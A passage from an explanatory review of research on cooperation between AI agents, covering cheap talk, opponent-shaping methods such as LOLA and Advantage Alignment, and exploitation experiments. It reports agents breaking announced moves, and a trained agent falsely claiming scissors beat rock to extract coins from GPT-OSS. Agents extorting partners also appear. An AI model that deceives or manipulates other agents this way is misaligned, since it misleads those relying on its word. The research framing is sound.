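| Claude Haiku 4.5, two selfish | Single | 2% | 53% |

Messages in English increased cooperation between GPT-4o agents but reduced it for the other two models. Compared with silence, English raised cooperation between two selfish GPT-4o agents from 0% to 14% in a single round, while decimal numbers lowered cooperation in mixed GPT-4o pairs from 49% to 34%. Randomly generated numbers could also reduce cooperation. In single rounds, two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 59% of the time when they saw such numbers and 95% of the time when they did not.

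Agents often cooperated less in repeated games. In the January study, GPT-4o pairs with at least one selfish agent generally cooperated less in the last of ten rounds than in a single-round game. Buscemi and colleagues found the same for GPT-4o in October, but not for every model. When two selfish Claude agents could write in English, their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 2% in a single-round game to 50% in the last of ten rounds.

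These results provide little evidence about reciprocity, because the agents knew that the game would last ten rounds and the researchers compared only the last one. According to the prompt printed in the October paper, only the penalty from the final round will count. Such an agent loses nothing if its partner retaliates in rounds two to nine, and in round ten defection is best whatever has happened before. The experiment is therefore closer to a single game with nine practice rounds than to the repeated games of the theory.

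### Announcements that agents do not keep

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others in turn, and then chose its actual move. After seeing the results, the agents rated how far they trusted one another, and they saw their own ratings before planning the next round. The table shows how often the announced and actual moves differed when all five agents ran on the same model.

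| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: five people split a restaurant bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol: a bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing: the lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma: one player must give up a reward | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods: players pay into a shared pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
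| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

In about 79% of the broken announcements across the table's 18 combinations, the agent's private plan already contained the mismatch. The share ranged from nearly 100% for GPT-5.2 in the diner's dilemma to 4.5% for the same model in the volunteer's dilemma, where it mostly changed its planned move after seeing the others' announcements. The planning prompt may have encouraged deception by asking separately what the agent would do and what it would say. A written plan also may not reflect how the model chose its move.

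Agents that break their announcements are not always trying to exploit others. In the diner's dilemma, everyone earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner gains 3.8 points by switching from cheap to expensive. GPT-5.2 agents typically announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Llama agents typically announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so all five earned almost the full 3 points.

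Honest announcements did not guarantee cooperation either. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, but they kept ordering the expensive dish and just stopped announcing that they would do otherwise. In the public goods game, Claude's announcements also became more honest, but its payoffs rose, from 5 points a round to about 6.

Shi and colleagues mixed the models to see which would gain. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent averaged 0.82 points a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02, and they averaged 2.62. Judging from the payoffs, the others nearly always ordered the expensive dish, while Llama ordered the cheap one in about 30% of rounds with GPT and half of rounds with Claude. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Mixed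 groups of GPT and Claude all earned about 2 points.

Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. One of their results doesn't fit this conclusion. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 points and the GPT agents 1.53, which implies that Llama ordered the expensive dish about two-thirds of the time and GPT only about a tenth. Large payoff gaps occurred mostly in games where one player's restraint directly benefits players who show none, or where only a few can win. A company therefore can't assume that one model will always exploit another.

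### What talk adds to a rule about moves

An agent that checked announcements against past moves would have lost much less. It might believe the other four once, order the cheap dish and get −1.8 points, then order the expensive dish for the remaining nine rounds and get 2 points each time. It would average 1.62 points, compared with 0.82 and 0.02 for the single Llama agent. Once there is a record of moves, a promise that contradicts it deserves little weight. Messages are most useful when there is no record yet, which fits the large effect of a single chat before play.

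Messages and signals can help only if both sides interpret them the same way. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a donation game in which no pair met twice, so cooperation had to rest on reputation. After each round, the recipient published a 0 or a 1 about the donor. When agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, those running on OpenAI's o4-mini cooperated 20% of the time. When the prompt explained that 1 was approval and 0 a warning, they cooperated 99% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 10% to 81%, while GPT-4o Mini did not need the explanation, cooperating at least 99% of the time with or without it. The records in CoopEval also had no agreed meaning, and they brought agents little benefit.

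After a mistake, two tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating because each treats the other's retaliation as a new defection. If A defects by accident, B could write that it will defect once in return and then go back to cooperating. A can then let that defection pass. Under this arrangement, A has no reason to defect on purpose if δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat without messages.

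An apology is less useful, because a deliberate defector can apologise too. If one agent accepted every apology, the other could defect in every round and apologise each time. At the standard payoffs, a generous player can safely forgive at most a third of defections, and apologies do not raise that limit if sending them loses no points.

The evidence that talk repairs cooperation comes mainly from people. In Dvorak and Fehrler's error-prone games, chat before every round raised cooperation by 11 points. In Anwar and Georgalos's games, people who could chat before every round left about two-thirds of defections unpunished, but there were no accidental moves. None of the experiments here in which language models exchanged messages included accidental moves either, so they don't show whether two models would use a message to end a cycle of retaliation or to excuse the next defection.

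## Training agents to reciprocate

The language models in the experiments described so far had finished training before their first game. Developers can also train agents on the games themselves, usually by reinforcement learning. The agent plays many games, and an algorithm makes the moves that led to higher rewards more likely. When two agents learn this way at the same time, each to maximize its own reward, they usually end up defecting.

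### Why independent learners defect

Suppose A and B play an endlessly repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. A cooperates with probability r after B cooperates and never after B defects. B cooperates in a share x of rounds, whatever A does. On average, A then earns 3x − rx per round and B earns 3rx − x.

Each agent learns by changing its own number slightly to raise its own payoff, treating the other's number as fixed. B gains by raising x if r is above 1/3, so at r = 0.5 it starts to cooperate more. But A keeps lowering r, because giving less always raises its payoff if x is fixed. Once r falls below 1/3, B learns to defect, and both end up with nothing. If A had kept r at 0.5, B would have learned to cooperate in every round and A would have earned 2.5 points a round. A missed this outcome because it didn't account for how its own strategy determined what B learned.

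In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found the same failure to cooperate in pairs of memory-one agents that learned independently. The agents averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 each received for mutual defection and well below the −1 for mutual cooperation. Whole populations can also fail to cooperate, as Wolfe and Plotkin's did when all agents learned at the same speed.

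### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). It was the first method of opponent shaping, which means training an agent to influence what its partner learns.

Let θ1 and θ2 be the numbers that define the two strategies, and V1 and V2 the agents' expected payoffs. An independent learner changes θ1 to raise V1(θ1, θ2). A LOLA agent tries to raise V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), its payoff after the partner has taken one learning step. It assumes that the partner is an independent learner, whose step is Δθ2 = η∇₂V2. Here ∇₂ is the slope with respect to θ2, and η is the size of the step. For small steps, the LOLA agent changes θ1 in the direction

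∇₁V1 + η(∇₂V1)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V2.

The first term is ordinary learning. The second is the product of how much agent 1 gains when θ2 changes and how much θ1 alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.

In the example, the first term for A is −x. A gains 3 − r for each unit of x, and each unit of r adds 3 to the slope that B follows, so the second term is 3η(3 − r). At x = r = 0.5, the two terms add up to −0.5 + 7.5η. A therefore becomes more reciprocal if η is above 1/15.

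The table shows what the agent in each row earned per round in the experiments of Foerster and colleagues.

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns independently | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| Agent uses LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earned more by using LOLA than by learning independently, whichever method its partner used. Two LOLA agents usually learned something close to tit-for-tat. An independent learner also earned more against a LOLA agent than against another independent learner, but it earned less than the LOLA agent did.

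LOLA requires an agent to know the numbers that define its partner's strategy. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate these numbers, in a game where picking up coins of one's own colour is the cooperative behaviour. With estimation, the share of coins picked up that were the agent's own colour fell from about 80% to about 60%, where picking up every coin would give 50%. LOLA's assumption about its partner is also false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls such agents "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

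### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found a simpler way to get a similar effect in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. Reinforcement learning often relies on a move's "advantage", which is how much better the move is for an agent than its average result from the same position. Duque and colleagues assume that the partner chooses moves with higher expected payoffs more often. The agent can then influence its partner by changing the payoffs of the partner's moves, without simulating the partner's learning.

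Let A1(t) and A2(t) be the two agents' advantages in round t. Agent 1 learns from an adjusted advantage:

A*(t) = A1(t) + βδ · [Σ δᵗ⁻ᵏA1(k)] · A2(t),

where the sum covers all earlier rounds k, δ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the adjustment. The sum measures how well things have recently gone for agent 1. If the partner's earlier moves helped agent 1, then agent 1 can make those moves more attractive by helping the partner now. The added term has the following effect on a move's probability.

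| | Move helps the partner | Move harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Recent rounds went well for the agent | Rises | Falls |
| Recent rounds went badly for the agent | Falls | Rises |

Suppose β = 0.5, δ = 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2. If agent 1's only earlier advantage was 2, in the previous round, it is discounted to 1.8. The adjusted advantage is then −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = 1.12, and agent 1 learns to cooperate. If the earlier advantage was −2, the adjusted advantage is −2.12, and agent 1 learns to defect.

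Duque and colleagues trained agents on 16-round prisoner's dilemmas, and the agents closely resembled tit-for-tat players. The researchers also prove that the term their method adds is zero when the agents are already in a Nash equilibrium. This keeps cooperative equilibria stable, but it means the term can't move two agents out of constant defection once they have fully settled there.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents, which adds one such product for each partner. Every product contains the same sum of the agent's own past advantages, so the formula doesn't separate partners who helped from partners who did harm, which direct reciprocity would do.

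### Language models in three games

Small networks start from random strategies, whereas language models often start out fairly cooperative. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this protects them from learning to defect. They used three games of ten rounds:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are the standard ones, and the prompt calls the moves A and B.
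- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both know all the values. Each agent states how many items it wants, and if the claims exceed the supply, the agents share in proportion to their claims.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message before making its claim, and both see the hands and claims afterwards.

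In Trust-and-Split, the agents earn the most together when all ten coins go to whoever values them more. That agent then earns 100 points and the other earns 0, which averages 50 each over many rounds. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points.

Piche and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train each model against a copy of itself. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins.

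The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment eight times for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with their own copies and with always-cooperate, and lost only the first round to always-defect. The table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the first-named agent's points first. In Trust-and-Split, the "defector" is a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the "cooperator" is one trained to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards.

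| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment and its own copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Defector and its own copy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The defector scored very high against a cooperator, but against an Advantage Alignment agent it scored lower than the cooperator did in both games.

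In each of these two games, the average includes two of the eight training runs that ended in greedy play. If those two runs earned what defectors earn, the other six averaged about 119 points out of about 128 with their own copies in Split No-Comm, and 46 out of 50 in Trust-and-Split.

The failed runs also affect the results against cooperators. If they are left out in the same way, the Advantage Alignment agent scores about 131 points in Split No-Comm and the cooperator about 114, so the successful agents probably still took some advantage of cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, both score about 43, so the failed runs may explain the entire gap between them.

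Each agent also played only against agents from the same-numbered training run. The results therefore don't show whether agents from two separate Advantage Alignment runs would cooperate with each other, which matters if different companies train the agents.

### Agents trained to exploit a fixed partner

A fixed opponent such as always-defect is an easy test because it doesn't search for weaknesses. Piche and colleagues therefore used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new Qwen agents against partners that had stopped learning.

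When the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running at low reasoning effort, the new agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. In a single run against GPT-5 Nano, the agent began exploiting its partner after about 150 steps. When the partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

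This is good evidence that the trained agents reciprocate well enough to make cooperation the better choice. But the exploiter used the same small base model and an ordinary learning method, so a stronger exploiter might still find a weakness.

Piche and colleagues also tried telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where the model had to judge what counts as a defection.

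To find out which parts of the training mattered, the researchers removed one part at a time and trained each version three times. The table shows the average points agents scored when playing copies of themselves.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without older versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
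| Without the grouped comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

In the full method, an agent played an older version of itself in half of its games. The grouped comparison scores each game relative to other games that began with the same random draws, which separates skill from luck. Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in all three games.

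The method did not transfer easily to Olmo 3 7B, which failed in all three attempts at Trust-and-Split and began giving malformed answers after about 400 steps. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which rival companies might not share, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation for why shaping can produce cooperation. They trained agents that could watch a partner learn over several games. Against an independent learner, these agents learned extortion, cooperating just enough to keep the partner cooperating. When two of these extortioners kept learning against each other, both became cooperative.

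Two extortioners with fixed strategies end up earning nothing from each other. If they keep learning, however, both become more cooperative, because each returns enough of the other's cooperation to reward it.

This also explains the puzzling result that LOLA agents do worse when they look many learning steps ahead than when they look only a few. With few steps, the partner an agent imagines still resembles its real partner, another LOLA agent, and the two learn to cooperate. With many steps, the imagined partner becomes an independent learner that is easy to exploit, so both agents try to extort each other and earn little.

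Meulemans and colleagues found that agents needed to train with both independent learners and other learning-aware agents to learn to cooperate. Independent learners gave them an incentive to move from defection to extortion, and other learning-aware agents gave them an incentive to move from extortion to cooperation. When all the agents in a group were learning-aware, they continued to defect against each other.

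### Learning to recognise the partner

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got a similar result without building separate kinds of learner. Their agents were small recurrent networks, which process a game's history one round at a time. Each game lasted 100 rounds. Half of an agent's partners were other learning agents, and the other half were memory-one strategies with random probabilities. The agent wasn't told which partner it had.

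The researchers used two learning algorithms. One was a standard method called A2C. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict moves and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours the moves that do best in the simulation. With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then tested the proposed mechanism in separate steps:

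1. They trained an agent only against random memory-one strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, whose habit of adapting to its opponent made it easy to steer.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew the other into more cooperation during a game, and further training then reinforced the change.
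4. They returned to the mixed set of partners, in which agents face all these pressures at once. Early in training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later in it.

The evidence is clearer for PPI than for A2C. In step 2, the A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation, but its irregular play looked more like a complicated trick than standard extortion. In step 3, the A2C agents first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection.

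Two further experiments removed the agents' need to work out whom they were facing. In one, agents received their partner's identity, or its exact probabilities, before the game. In the other, they trained only against another learning agent. Both led to mutual defection. The first is the more convincing test because it removed only the need to identify partners and kept them equally varied. In the second, PPI's network was also pretrained on different games.

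These results may help explain why ordinary training made Piche and colleagues' language models greedy. Those models played only against copies of themselves. When the researchers added older versions but left out the Advantage Alignment term, the models still became greedy, perhaps because the older versions were too alike. Weis and colleagues, who tested only small networks in the prisoner's dilemma, suggest that varied partners could make language models cooperative too, since these models already adapt to their prompts.

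### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used a method called ShapeLLM to test whether one language model can steer what another learns. Both agents used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The ordinary learner updated after every 20-round game. The other agent, the shaper, updated only after five games, to maximise its total reward across all five. Its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, which showed how its partner's behaviour was changing.

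They tested exploitation in three games. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses one if they don't. In chicken, each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, but both lose heavily if neither swerves.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
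| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further until it was defecting almost all the time against a partner that almost always cooperated. Partners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time all ended up earning less than 0.1 points a round.

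This goes beyond extortion, which leaves the partner better off cooperating than defecting. Here the partner could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, so the shaper relied on a partner that had failed to learn the best reply. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured these payoffs after training had stopped, so the figures don't show whether the partner would eventually have recovered.

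The extra information in the prompt was not enough by itself to produce cooperation. When an ordinary learner received a count of outcomes from the current game only, both players still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

The same method could also improve results for both sides. In a stag hunt, where two players earn most by hunting a stag together but can safely hunt hares alone, ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points. With a shaper, each player earned 3.96 points. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The partner, whose payoffs had not changed, then learned to cooperate and earned 2.86 points instead of 1.

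However, rewarding an agent for the sum of both players' points can leave it open to exploitation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper this goal, the incentives favoured an outcome in which the shaper cooperated and its partner defected. Piche and colleagues gave their cooperators the same goal, and defectors exploited them too.

### Could the same methods make exploitation easier?

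Methods that train an agent to steer its partner towards cooperation can also train it to exploit the partner. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, describing LOLA as "a way to exploit a naive learner". They expected that others could exploit LOLA in turn, unless it was an equilibrium among learning methods.

Garcia Segura and colleagues reply that their experiments take place in simple games and pose no immediate risk to deployed agents. They hope the work will raise awareness and help others develop countermeasures. Piche and colleagues accept that their demonstration could help people manipulate models in the short run, but think exposing the weakness is better in the long run. They also say their aim differs from ShapeLLM's because they want agents that cooperate without being exploitable.

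The experiments provide a better reason to publish opponent-shaping research. The agents that deceived GPT-OSS and GPT-5 Nano learned to do so through ordinary reinforcement learning, which is already widely available, so keeping opponent shaping secret would not have protected those models. Advantage Alignment also produced agents that resisted the same kind of attack.

But this kind of defence protects only the agents that use it. Two shapers may push each other towards cooperation, but a shaper has a strong incentive to exploit an ordinary learner. An agent frozen after training can still be exploited if it adapts during each game, as did the frozen partner that Weis and colleagues' agents learned to extort. The Advantage Alignment agents were also frozen, but their strategy made cooperation the best reply. If such an agent kept learning from its interactions after deployment, a shaper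 could try to change that strategy.
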